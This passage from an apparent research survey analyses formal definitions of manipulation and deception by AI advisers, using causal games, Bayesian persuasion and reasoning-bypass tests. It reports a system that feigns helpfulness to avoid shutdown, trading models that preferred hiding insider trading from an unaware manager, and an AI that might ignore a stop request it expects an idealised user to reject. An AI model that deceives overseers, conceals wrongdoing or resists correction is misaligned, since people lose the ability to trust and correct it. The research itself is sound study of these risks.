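An uninfluenceable process treats her answer as evidence. Write R for a possible goal, μ for a possible environment, which includes the patient, and h for everything the adviser has observed. Then

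P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

The term P(R | μ) doesn't depend on what the adviser does. After a leading question and the answer "quick recovery", the probability that she really wants a quick recovery is only 0.5/0.9, about 56%, so the plan for quick recovery is worth about 5.6 on average. If she says she would rather avoid the operation, the adviser can believe her and get 4. The leading question is therefore worth 0.9 × 5.6 + 0.1 × 4, or about 5.4. A neutral question is worth 7, so the adviser now has a reason to ask neutrally.

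Armstrong and colleagues prove that an uninfluenceable process is always unriggable, and that the converse holds if the set of possible environments is rich enough. Without that condition, an adviser can still benefit from influencing the stated goal in an unriggable process. Suppose a confusing question makes every patient state the opposite of her real goal. Each goal still comes up half the time, so the adviser hasn't made either one more likely. But if avoiding an operation is easier for the patients who want a quick recovery, and a quick recovery is easier for those who want to avoid an operation, the confusing question always gives the adviser the easier goal.

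The neutral question works well here because the patient already has a goal for it to reveal. A real patient may never have thought about the choice, and may form a preference only as she answers. Two fair ways of raising the subject might then leave her with different preferences, neither of which she had before. The designers could still supply P(R | μ), perhaps by deciding that one way of asking is authoritative, but the formula would then rest on their decision about what counts as her values.

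Uninfluenceable learning also protects only the adviser's picture of the goal. An adviser that has correctly learned Derek's ambition might still turn him into an unhappy poet. (Carroll and colleagues use "uninfluenceable" differently, for a person whose development no policy can alter.)

### What the principal would conclude after ideal reflection

The missing fact could be what someone would conclude under ideal conditions, since that doesn't depend on how an adviser raises the subject. Byrnes considers a test on which an AI manipulates a person if it pushes them away from what an idealised copy of them would conclude, given unlimited time and good circumstances for reflection, and counsels them if it pushes them towards those conclusions. Unlike the other two baselines, this one allows an adviser to improve on what would have happened without the advice.

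In the treatment example, the idealised patient would know her test results and choose surgery exactly when it was better. The lab report and the frightening story both move the real patient towards that choice. Both count as counsel because the criterion depends only on which choice the message moves her towards, not on how it does so. If we asked the idealised patient what she thinks of the story as a method, she would be judging the influence herself, and the distance between the two patients' conclusions would no longer matter.

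Ideal reflection may not have a single result either. Byrnes wonders whether a person with infinite time would go mad, how many people would end up with true beliefs, and whether we would be happy with the outcome. One of his readers accepted that idealised values would separate help from manipulation if they existed, but thought that people's desires contradict each other and have no coherent extrapolation. If so, the order in which someone hears the arguments might affect the conclusions they reach.

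Another reader suggests combining the conclusions a person would reach along many possible paths. In a version sketched in the discussion, an AI might consider all the future versions of the person that its possible actions could lead to, and take an action only if they approved of it on the whole. This handles some cases well. Suppose an advertisement would persuade anyone who saw it to want to fill the world with paperclips. Most future versions of the person haven't seen it. They can ask an honest AI what would happen if they did, and they hate the answer, so the AI doesn't show the advertisement.

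The same sketch includes a harder case, in which an AI can choose experiences that change how much someone cares about cats compared with dogs. Suppose the first experience moves them by 1/2 in one direction or the other, the second by 1/4, the third by 1/8 and so on. If both directions are equally likely each time, the future versions are spread evenly from 1 below the starting point to 1 above it, and their average is the starting point. But suppose there is only one experience, and it moves people towards cats by 1. If half of the versions have had it, the average moves by 0.5, and if a tenth have, by 0.1. The average depends on how much weight each path gets, and somebody has to choose the weights.

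The reader who proposed combining paths would use the person's values to choose which paths count, but those values depend partly on the paths. The result would be a fixed point, a set of values by which the person would approve of the paths that produced it, and there may be more than one. The original Bob would exclude the futures in which he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and the conspiracy theorist might exclude all the others. Each could then call his own values the product of legitimate reflection.

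Someone also has to specify what makes the conditions ideal. Carroll and colleagues mention the philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer, who would have to be omniscient, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to use what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. Nobody can put a patient in either condition and ask her. Designers would have to estimate her answer from the feedback of an ordinary person, using a theory of which parts of that feedback are mistakes. If she says she dreads surgery, they would have to use the theory to judge whether ideal reflection would remove the dread or keep it as one of her values.

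Byrnes adds that he has no idea how to train the kind of AI he works on to have such an abstract aim. He also asks whether an AI with this aim would still accept correction now. If the patient told it to stop, it might carry on because it expected her idealised copy to disagree.

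## Defining deception by intention and false belief

The baselines above compare a principal with some other version of herself. A causal definition of deception instead compares her beliefs with the facts, so nobody has to work out how she would have developed or what she would conclude on reflection. Unlike the tests based on incentives, it allows an adviser to inform people but not to lie to them. It is much less useful for identifying manipulation that leaves nobody with a false belief.

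### Belief, intention and deception in a causal game

Ward, Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli define deception in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), using causal games with more than one agent. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) restate the definition and put it to work in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. It depends only on how agents behave:

- An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that it was false.
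- An agent intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for acting, so that it would be just as happy with another policy if the outcome were certain anyway.
- One agent deceives another about a statement if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other believes the statement, the statement is false, and the deceiver doesn't believe it.

In their first example, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the signaller knows which. It either defends or retreats, and a target sees this and decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 for not being attacked, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The target wants to attack only a weak signaller.

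Suppose the target attacks whenever the signaller retreats. A weak signaller then gets 1 by retreating and 2 by defending, so it defends, and the target leaves it alone. The target would have done the same if it had seen that the signaller was strong, but would have attacked if it had seen that the signaller was weak. By the definition, the target therefore falsely believes that the signaller is strong. The signaller intends the target's decision, because if it were safe from attack anyway, it would retreat and get 3. So the weak signaller deceives the target.

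The definition can also guide training. In a second game, the target has to guess a number that only the signaller can see. The signaller can gain only through the target's guess, usually when it is correct, but one time in ten it gains more from a particular wrong guess. Without safeguards, the signaller learned to deceive. Sahbane and colleagues then used a path-specific objective to remove the signaller's influence on the target. This also removed its only way to gain, so it learned nothing, just as the treatment adviser had no reason to show the lab report. They next tried a "shield", which rejects a better-scoring policy if it deceives the target in any possible situation. With the shield, the signaller learned to report the true number every time.

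These games are very small, with a single step and a target whose policy never changes. The shield also requires an honest policy to start from and information about which statements are true, so designers of a treatment adviser could use it only for patients whose best treatment they already knew.

An earlier definition used neither belief nor intention. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) compares what someone does with what they would have done if they had seen the relevant fact. In one example, an AI system that may or may not share human goals always helps people, because it would lose far more from being shut down than it could gain by refusing. Its overseer never shuts it down, but would if they saw that its goals were bad, so the system has an incentive to deceive them. This definition also covers cases where a system misleads people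 as a side effect of pursuing something else, which the later definition excludes by requiring intention.

### Aims and side effects

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) illustrates intention with the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. Bob wouldn't burn down his garage if the insurer were going to pay anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still start the fire if Alice's car were going to burn anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy it, even if he knows the fire will do so.

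Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) had already made this idea precise in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. Write U(a) for the utility of action a, and U(a′, O(a)) for the utility of another action a′ if the outcome O were what it would have been under a. The agent intends to affect O by doing a if, for some alternative a′,

E[U(a)] ≤ E[U(a′, O(a))].

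Someone may need several reasons to act, so O can be a set of outcomes, as long as no smaller set satisfies the inequality.

Whether someone intends an outcome can depend on which alternatives the modeller includes. Suppose someone can save George, save both Tom and Jim but lose a new pair of shoes, or do nothing. They value the shoes slightly more than one life, so they save George. Compared with doing nothing, they intend only to save George. Their intention to protect the shoes shows up only when the modeller includes saving Tom and Jim as an alternative. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore allow the alternatives to include what society sees as the moral choice, which brings a norm into an otherwise causal definition.

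Intention separates aims from side effects, but it doesn't separate teaching from manipulating. Suppose surgery is better for a patient, and one adviser shows her the lab report while another tells her a frightening story. Either message gives a utility of 1. If she were going to believe that surgery is better anyway, silence would also give 1. The inequality therefore holds for both messages, so both advisers intend her to believe that surgery is better.

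Ward and colleagues prove that a graph allows an agent to intend an outcome exactly when it contains a directed path from the decision through the outcome to utility, which is also the condition for allowing an instrumental control incentive. In one of their examples, a recommender system whose goal is to keep a user watching has two optimal policies, which the paper calls "helpful" and "manipulative". The helpful policy shows the user whatever genre they prefer, and the manipulative policy shows them addictive content. The intended outcome of both is that the user keeps watching.

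If the causal diagram gives the patient's fear its own variable, intention can distinguish the storyteller from an adviser whose accurate report happens to frighten her. The storyteller intends her fear, because the story works by frightening her, while the adviser doesn't. But someone who shows a smoker a photograph of diseased lungs also intends to alarm him, so intending someone's fear can't be enough for manipulation.

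### Looking for intentions in language models

A language model's aims are hard to read from its internal workings, so Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural test. A system intends an outcome if it changes what it does once someone else guarantees that outcome. They tried this informally on GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was coming, it recommended aspirin. This change is some evidence that the model had intended to get the user to seek help.

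Another case shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user said they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. But the model may have failed to recognise the instructions until the user named the explosive, or the new wording may have made it more cautious.

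Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, ran a larger test on two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each played a trading system that had used inside information and now had to answer a manager's question about it. A false denial can mislead only a manager who doesn't already know the truth. The models' preference for concealment was higher with an unaware manager, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen, so the chance to mislead seems to have been part of the reason they preferred it. But the effect depended heavily on wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the question was phrased positively, and only 8 and 1 when it was phrased negatively.

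It is also hard to establish what a language model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a model's beliefs depend far more on context than a person's do. In another of Shkolnikov's experiments, the models had to choose one of ten options secretly and name it later. Every run was identical until the models were asked to name their choice, yet their answers varied across all ten options, so they couldn't have been reporting a choice made earlier.

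Some researchers avoid half of this problem by dropping intention. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, counts a signal as deceptive if it systematically gives people false beliefs that change their actions in the signaller's favour. This definition is easier to test, and it keeps the requirement of false belief, which separates deceiving people from informing them.

### Why truth makes the difference

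Suppose an adviser recommends surgery to every patient because its maker profits from operations, and every patient trusts it. Surgery is better for 20% of them. The adviser deceives the other 80% about which treatment is better, but not the 20%. Its message, incentive and intention are the same in every case, so whether it deceives a patient depends only on the patient's medical condition.

Truth is a relation between a belief and the world, so nobody could tell whether a belief is true by examining what the adviser stands to gain. A modeller can still represent truth causally by comparing the belief B with the state of the world W, which requires no norm of good reasoning. This is a considerable advantage over the philosophical accounts of manipulation, including the trickery account, which needs norms for emotion and attention as well as belief.

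The drawback is that the adviser in the story model, which tells its frightening story only when surgery really is better, doesn't deceive anyone about which treatment is better. A defender can reply that it deceives the patient about the complication in the story, which is very rare but which she may now think is common. If she would have taken medication on learning the true rate, then by the definition she believes that the complication is common, and the adviser has deceived her about it. But if she is so frightened that she would refuse medication even after learning the rate, her choice doesn't depend on whether the complication is common. By the same definition she then has no such belief, so a story that works through fear alone doesn't count as deception.

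### A prosecutor who tells only the truth

True statements can also serve someone who doesn't care whether the listener gets things right. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who wants the correct verdict. Both initially put the probability of guilt at 0.3, and the judge convicts if the evidence raises it to at least 0.5. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order, but must tell the judge how the investigation works and report its result honestly.

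The prosecutor's best investigation always gives the result "guilty" for a guilty defendant, and gives it for an innocent one with probability 3/7. The chance of a "guilty" result is then

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6,

and the probability that a defendant with that result is guilty is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. This is just enough to convict, assuming that the judge convicts when the two verdicts are equally good. The prosecutor can't do better, because the judge's probabilities have to average 0.3 across all defendants, so at most 60% of them can reach 0.5.

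| Investigation | Convictions per 100 defendants | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Reveals everything | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's choice | 60 | 30 | 70 |

The judge reasons perfectly and knows what the prosecutor is trying to do, but *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy* (2025) observes that she still has to convict. Yet she gets no more verdicts right than if there had been no investigation. The prosecutor's honesty makes this possible. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) notes that if the prosecutor could say anything, the judge would ignore it and always acquit.

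The same method works on patients. Suppose an adviser whose maker profits from operations recommends surgery to everyone who needs it and to a quarter of those who don't, and publishes this policy. Half of the patients who get this recommendation need surgery, which is just enough to persuade patients to follow it. The surgery rate rises to 40%, twice the share of patients who need it, and only 80% of patients get the right treatment, the same share as with no adviser.

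Someone who denies that this is manipulation can point out that nothing was false or hidden and that nobody's reasoning failed. They then have to accept that an adviser may choose which truths people learn entirely for its own benefit, as long as it discloses how it chooses. They could still object on other grounds. The philosopher Thomas Mitchell and a co-author argue that even rational persuasion can be wrongful.

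Anyone who says the prosecutor manipulates the judge must accept that a fully informed and fully rational person can be manipulated, and must find the fault in how the prosecutor chose the investigation. Klenk's account finds it there, because the prosecutor didn't choose the investigation for its potential to reveal reasons. But if the only existing test had the same error rates, the judge would see the same results and reach the same verdicts, and few people would call that manipulation. The answer therefore depends on which better tests were available and whether the prosecutor had a duty to the judge to use one.

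Asking about the prosecutor's incentives, instead of what the prosecutor owed, gives a test that the prosecutor fails but the frightening adviser passes. The prosecutor would plainly have chosen a different investigation if they had wanted only correct verdicts. The adviser that tells the frightening story only when surgery is better would not have acted differently, since it already wants what is best for the patient.

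The causal definition of deception oddly treats a reasonable bet that turns out badly as a false belief. In the prosecutor example, a judge who convicts an innocent person acts as she would if she had seen proof of guilt, and she would have acquitted on seeing proof of innocence. By this definition, she "believes" the defendant is guilty and the prosecutor has deceived her, although the judge knows that half of the people she convicts are innocent. The same problem arises in the signalling game, where a target who knows that every signaller defends still thinks this one is 90% likely to be strong, which is the correct probability.

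### Choosing what to show

Most people who select evidence don't disclose how they selected it. In *Causal Persuasion*, Burkovskaya and Starkov (2026) model a sender who can't falsify data but can choose which variables someone else sees. Suppose people with an MBA earn more than others, but only because ability and social skills raise both earnings and the chance of taking the degree. An employee who sees only this correlation can't tell whether the degree raises pay or high earners are more likely to take it.

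A business school then draws the employee's attention to job experience. In the data, experience has no correlation with having an MBA, but it does among people with the same earnings. Only one causal graph of the three variables fits this pattern:

MBA → earnings ← experience.

Even a careful employee, who accepts a causal explanation only if the data rule out the alternatives, concludes that the degree raises pay. This conclusion is false even though every figure was correct.

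If high earnings really did lead people to take MBAs, the school could not convince a careful employee of the reverse by any choice of variables, because some graph with the true direction would always fit the data. Nor can a sender convince anyone of a causal link between two uncorrelated variables. A naive employee, who accepts any story that fits the data, is much easier to mislead. The sender may even be able to replace one of this employee's true beliefs with a false one while correcting a mistake.

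Correcting the false belief can be harder than creating it. An employer who wants to show that the degree has no effect on earnings has to reveal every common cause of the two. If the employer reveals only ability, the employee still sees the correlation that social skills produce. This is partly because the model's careful employee considers only graphs made of variables they have seen. If they allowed for an unmentioned common cause, the school's evidence wouldn't settle whether the degree affects earnings.

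The definition of deception fits this case well. If the school doesn't believe that the degree raises pay, it has intentionally caused a decision through a false belief that it doesn't share, even though its statements were true. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adapts the same conditions to algorithms and explicitly includes strategic omissions and technically true but misleading outputs.

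### Requiring a more accurate picture

These cases suggest a stricter rule for advisers, on which a person's whole picture of the situation has to become more accurate, and not just each sentence she hears. Using probabilities instead of all-or-nothing beliefs would also avoid the odd verdict on the prosecutor. One common measure of error is the squared difference between someone's probability for a statement and the truth, which counts as 1 or 0. Before the investigation, the judge's average error about guilt is

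0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.21.

Afterwards, her error is 0.25 for the 60% of defendants with a "guilty" result and 0 for the rest, an average of 0.15. So the prosecutor has made her beliefs more accurate, even though her verdicts are no better. An investigation that revealed everything would have reduced the error to 0. The rule therefore permits the prosecutor's investigation if the baseline is no investigation and forbids it if the baseline is the best investigation available, so somebody has to choose this baseline too.

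The rule also permits manipulation towards true beliefs. Suppose surgery is better for the patient, and the frightening story raises her probability of this from 20% to 90%. Her squared error on that question falls from 0.64 to 0.01. Suppose the story also raises her estimate of the complication rate from 1% to 30%, when the true rate is 0.1%. That adds an error of about 0.09, so her total error still falls from 0.64 to 0.10. Designers could give the complication rate more weight, but they would need to justify the weights. Requiring every belief to improve would rule out the story, but also many helpful simplifications.

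Even that strict version would miss an adviser that told the patient the exact complication rate and then described the complication so vividly that she could think of nothing else. Her beliefs might all be accurate, but she would choose the right treatment out of terror. Omitting information can raise the same problem without appealing to fear. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (2025) uses the term "rational manipulation" for certain cases in which someone argues for a thesis they believe is true and justified while knowing of other correct information. An adviser might leave out an accurate statistic because it expects the patient to misread it and choose the wrong treatment. The omission would keep her beliefs about the treatments more accurate, but she might still resent it.

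A definition of deception that requires a false belief also misses changes of value, because a value, such as how much someone dislikes having an operation, is neither true nor false. Suppose the patient values a quick recovery after surgery at 6 but her dislike of having an operation counts for −8. Surgery is then worth −2 to her, compared with 0 for medication. Over several months, an adviser praises brave patients until her dislike counts for only −3, which makes surgery worth 3. If the adviser then tells her that surgery suits her better, she will believe it, and her belief will be true because the adviser has changed what she values.

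Some changes in values rest on factual mistakes, such as an exaggerated idea of how painful an operation is, and a test of accuracy can detect those mistakes. A moral realist might add that values themselves can be correct or mistaken, so the test could cover them too. The designers would then have to know which values were correct before they could tell whether the adviser had improved someone's values.

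## Separating influence through reasoning from influence around it

A test of accuracy can't detect an adviser that frightens a patient into a true belief. The fault seems to lie in the route the message takes, which isn't visible in the five-variable graph of the treatment example because the single variable B covers everything that happens in the patient's mind. A more detailed graph could show the route. Manipulation would then be influence that reaches a belief by a path that avoids deliberation, a causal version of the idea that manipulation bypasses reason. This test separates the lab report from the frightening story, but its results depend on which variable the modeller labels "deliberation", and observation alone may not be enough to determine that.

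### The bypass test

Two paths replace the arrow from the message to the patient's belief:

M → X → D → B and M → A → B.

X is the evidence she takes from the message, D is the treatment she favours after weighing that evidence, and A is her emotional state. Her belief is B = b(D, A). She believes D is the best treatment when she is calm, but when she is frightened she believes surgery is best, whatever D is.

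Write D(m) and A(m) for the values these variables take after message m, and m₀ for silence. A message influences her belief around deliberation if

b(D(m₀), A(m)) ≠ b(D(m₀), A(m₀)).

The left side is what she would believe if the message affected her emotions as it actually does but left her deliberation as it is under silence. The right side is what she believes under silence, namely that medication is better. The complication in the story is very rare, so weighing it as evidence would not change which treatment she favours.

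| | Lab report | Frightening story |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment her deliberation favours | Surgery | Medication |
| Emotional state | Calm | Afraid |
| Belief | Surgery | Surgery |
| Belief if her deliberation were as it is under silence | Medication | Surgery |

The last row differs from her belief under silence only for the story, so only the story counts as manipulation.

Designers can use the same graph to write a better training objective. When they cut every path to the patient's belief, the adviser had no reason to show her the report. Suppose they cut only the path through emotion and score each policy as if she stayed calm. Showing the report when surgery is better then scores 1.0, and showing the hard-to-follow report, which convinces nine patients in ten, scores 0.98. Telling the story scores 0.8, the same as silence. This objective rewards the adviser for informing her but not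 for frightening her, though it also gives the adviser no reason to avoid frightening her by accident.

Suppose the adviser shows her the report and also tells her the story. If we hold her deliberation as it would have been had the adviser said nothing, fear alone would lead her to believe in surgery, so the message is manipulative under the test. But if we leave her deliberation as it actually is and remove only the fear, she still believes in surgery because the report convinced her. The designers therefore have to decide whether manipulation means that fear would have been enough to change her mind or that fear was needed to change it.

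### Emotions, wording and defaults

The photograph of diseased lungs is a harder case. The smoker already knew the risks, so the picture gives him little new evidence and influences him by alarming him. The test therefore counts it as manipulation, although his alarm is appropriate to the danger. A modeller could permit the photograph by adding an arrow from emotion to deliberation, on the grounds that being upset makes the smoker take a known risk seriously. But the patient's fear also affects her deliberation, because it makes the rare complication seem important when she weighs the treatments. If the new arrow makes the photograph legitimate, it can do the same for the story. To distinguish the two, the modeller would have to decide how much fear each danger warrants.

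An argument can also exploit a bias without bypassing deliberation. When Gorin's doctor quoted the death rate instead of the survival rate, his patient could think carefully about the figure and still refuse the treatment. In the graph above, the message works through the evidence and her deliberation, so it passes the test. A stricter test could require her to reach the same conclusion from any two messages with the same content. But an adviser has to use some wording, and even if it gives both figures, one has to come first.

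The dispute over nudges shows that the same influence can be classified as working through reasoning or around it. A nudge changes how options are presented, without removing any or adding penalties. For example, a hospital might give patients a form with one treatment already ticked. Critics and supporters have mostly agreed that nudges bypass reasoning, but in 2019 the philosopher Neil Levy argued that most nudges give people reasons. On his view, a ticked box is an implicit recommendation, and it is rational to follow a recommendation from someone who probably knows more than you do.

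Levy discusses an experiment in which lung specialists read about a patient and decided whether to order a scan. In one group, 54% ordered it. Another group read that a colleague had already ordered the scan but that nobody had carried it out yet, and 71% let it go ahead. The experimenters attributed the difference to an irrational bias, because they thought the decision should depend only on clinical facts. Levy replies that a qualified colleague's decision is evidence about what those facts support.

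He needs a standard for what counts as reasoning, and his earlier paper *Nudges in a post-truth world* offers one. A process is a proper part of reasoning if it "regularly and reliably supports better deliberation", whether or not it involves conscious thought. But fear may well meet this standard too, since it generally helps people avoid danger.

In *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too*, Thomas Douglas applies such standards to an imagined prison cafeteria where the staff spray a thirst-inducing hormone into the air because the prisoners drink too little water. Thirst normally serves people's ends well, so by the standard of Andreas Schmidt, another defender of nudges, the spray doesn't exploit anything irrational. Douglas argues that under Levy's defence, some interventions of this kind would also count as giving reasons. He presents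 this as a problem both for defenders of nudges and for people who object that such interventions fail to treat their targets as rational.

The standard also depends on how a modeller describes the situation. Douglas makes this point about a nudge that puts healthy food at eye level. Whether choosing what catches your eye is a good method may depend on whether the situation is described as "choosing food" or "choosing food in a prison cafeteria". Similarly, fear may be a good guide to danger in general but a poor guide to rare complications described vividly.

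The table shows whether each influence goes through deliberation or around it under two definitions.

| Influence | Deliberation is slow, conscious weighing of evidence | Deliberation is any process that usually helps people respond to reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Lab report | Through | Through |
| Frightening story | Around | Through |
| Photograph of lungs | Around | Through |
| Giving the death rate instead of the survival rate | Around, if her reaction to the wording is automatic | Through |
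| Ticked box | Around | Through |

The narrow definition condemns everything except the report, and the broad one permits everything. Neither permits the photograph and forbids the story.

Influence through good reasoning can still serve someone else's ends. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, accepts that people can reason well while being nudged, but warns that designers can rely on this to steer them. A hospital that profits from operations could preselect surgery on a form, and a patient could sensibly take this as medical advice. Levy would say that the hospital has given her a bad reason, much as a liar does. That seems right, but then the fault lies in the recommendation, not in the path by which it influenced her. Conversely, influence can bypass reasoning and still produce true beliefs. Grundmann, in *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*,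 describes doing this for people who ignore evidence by triggering automatic processes, sometimes including their biases.

### Why behaviour may not supply the label

Perhaps experiments could establish which processes count as deliberation, by distracting people and seeing which influences grow stronger. Defaults do affect people more when they are tired or busy. This seems to show that defaults bypass reasoning, but Levy argues that a reasoning process should produce the same result, because someone who has no time to work out an answer has good reason to rely more on advice.

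Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general result about this kind of ambiguity. They split a person into a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. Her policy π is what she does in every situation, so

p(R) = π.

An observer who knows the policy π completely still can't work out the planner p and reward function R that produced it. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, even if it does so by ignoring the reward function and always outputting the same policy.

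Suppose the patient always chooses medication when she has heard nothing and surgery when she has heard the frightening story. At least four descriptions fit this behavior.

| What she wants | How she turns wants into choices |
|---|---|
| To avoid an operation | Well when calm, but fear takes over after the story |
| To avoid an operation, unless she has heard the story, and then to have one | Perfectly in both situations |
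| To have an operation | She does the opposite of what she wants when calm, and fear takes over after the story |
| Nothing | She follows a fixed rule, "medication unless I have heard the story" |

Under the first description, the story bypassed her reasoning. Under the second, it changed what she wanted, and her reasoning never failed. Repeating the experiment wouldn't show which description is right, because all four predict the same choices.

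Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any such program has to contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour. The description on which the person wants nothing contains hardly anything else, so it is among the simplest. Reversing a sensible description adds only a minus sign to the wants and another to the planner, which makes the program almost no longer, so we can't use simplicity to tell a person's goals from their exact opposite. A realistic description needs further detail, such as how strongly each bias affects each kind of choice. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this makes it more complex than the absurd ones. Their results assume a reasonable programming language.

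The theorem is about wants and planners, not variables called "deliberation" and "emotion". It still applies to the bypass test because calling a variable "deliberation" identifies it as the part of the planner that works properly, and nobody can judge what works properly without some view of what the person wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a description of the person to define manipulation as overriding their reward function. An AI system does this if it puts someone in a situation where their behaviour serves that function badly. They use this definition to separate informative advertisements from manipulative ones. In the table above, the story overrides the patient's wants on the first description but not on the second. But the definition depends only on results. If she wants the better treatment, and surgery is better, then telling her the story serves her wants perfectly and staying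 silent overrides them. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their definition counts failing to make someone fully rational as an override, and that it doesn't capture mental integrity or self-determination.

People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and still hope that a few modest ones will make the task possible. One candidate is that people choose better when calm than when frightened. This assumption would pick out the first description of the patient and reject the other three, but it would give the wrong answer for the smoker if he makes his best decision while the photograph upsets him. Judgments about rationality also vary between cultures, and people's judgments of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

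Knowledge of the brain might help too. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player, Alice, who calls with a very strong hand. Her opponent, Bob, has been betting confidently but can win only with one particular pair of cards. Alice may want the money and call because her cards make her likely to win. Or she may want to please Bob by letting him win, and call because his confidence suggests he has the pair. Her call fits both explanations, but if Alice were a computer program, someone could read the code and see whether she estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are high, or estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls when they are low.

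Reading the code works only if variables with names like "cards" and "chance of winning" really represent those things, and nothing in a brain is labeled this way. A neuroscientist might be able to show that the frightening story and the lab report affect the patient's choice through different circuits. That would be progress, because it would show that the graph needs two paths, but it wouldn't show that the circuit involved in fear is not part of reasoning, which is what Levy's opponents and defenders disagree about.

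### A boundary around the person

One online suggestion is to define manipulation as influence that breaks through a person's boundary. Any influence would be acceptable if it came through channels she controls, so the definition would avoid classifying what happens inside her. The suggestion builds on work by the researcher Andrew Critch, who has described such boundaries with Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside, so that anyone who knows the blanket's state learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside.

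Write I for the person's inner state, K for the boundary and O for the outside world. Each affects its own future, and influence between inside and outside has to pass through K:

O ⇄ K ⇄ I.

The graph has no arrow between O and I. A natural way to measure a breach is the conditional mutual information

Mut(Iₜ₊₁ ; Oₜ | Iₜ, Kₜ),

which is how much the outside world now reveals about her next inner state, given her present inner state and the state of the boundary. It is zero if everything that got in came through the boundary. The proposal compares a person to a bacterium, whose membrane has channels that let some things in, and allows that real boundaries leak a little.

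This definition needs no theory of good reasoning, and it works well for brain surgery or an injected drug, but it has trouble with speech. The patient hears the frightening story and reads the lab report, so both reach her through the channels she normally uses to take in information. Once the modeller knows what she has heard and read, the modeller learns nothing more about her reaction from the rest of the outside world. The breach is therefore zero for both the report and the story.

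The modeller could move the boundary inwards to include her interpretation of what she hears, as the proposal does. But the story frightens her only because she understands it, so it also passes through her interpretation. To count the story as a breach, the boundary would have to consist of whatever lets her assess a message before it affects her, and the modeller would then be labelling deliberation again under another name. Douglas's thirst spray raises a similar difficulty, because the hormone enters by an ordinary channel if the boundary is the body's surface, including the nose and lungs, but bypasses the boundary if it is perception.

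"Control" is unclear too. A patient can close a book or leave a room, but she can't decide not to understand a sentence she has already heard. Listeners take in almost all speech before they can judge whether they should.

### Experiments that block one route

Researchers can still learn something about a route of influence by removing it and seeing whether the influence survives. The best example builds on the finding that conversations with an AI can reduce belief in conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo argue with believers, using evidence tailored to each person. *Science*, which published it, later issued an expression of concern because the paper and its analysis had applied different rules for screening participants (Phelan, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*).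 The corrected analysis includes 2,044 believers and still finds that the conversations reduced belief by about 20%.

Those experiments left open why the conversations worked. The evidence may have convinced people, or they may have responded to the model's patience, fluency or apparent authority. *Just the facts* describes a follow-up with 1,297 participants and eight versions of the conversation with GPT-4. The researchers told some participants that the AI was trying to change their minds and asked others to debate it. In other versions, they had the model give only facts without otherwise trying to persuade, or keep its explanations short. Belief fell in all these versions, but not when the researchers told the model to persuade people without counterevidence.

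In the split-belief graph, that last version sets X to "no evidence" and leaves the other path open. The null result suggests that the model's manner alone couldn't produce the effect, at least for these beliefs and this model. The version with an announced aim shows that the effect didn't depend on hiding the attempt to persuade. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* also reports a separate experiment with 955 participants, in which the conversations still worked when people thought they were talking to a human, so the effect didn't require them to see the source as a machine.

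But removing facts blocks the evidence variable, not deliberation. A striking fact could change someone's mind by embarrassing them, and a good question could make them think again without giving them any evidence. Other findings do fit a route through deliberation. When the researchers classified the model's persuasive strategies, appeals to reasoning were the only kind that significantly accounted for the change in belief. People who felt persuaded mostly credited the model's rational, evidence-based approach, and people with a more open-minded thinking style changed their beliefs more. These findings are weaker evidence than the comparison between versions, because the researchers didn't assign thinking styles at random and people may not know what persuaded them.

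Even when influence works through evidence, the evidence may be bad. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) report in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that AI conversations can also promote conspiracy theories.

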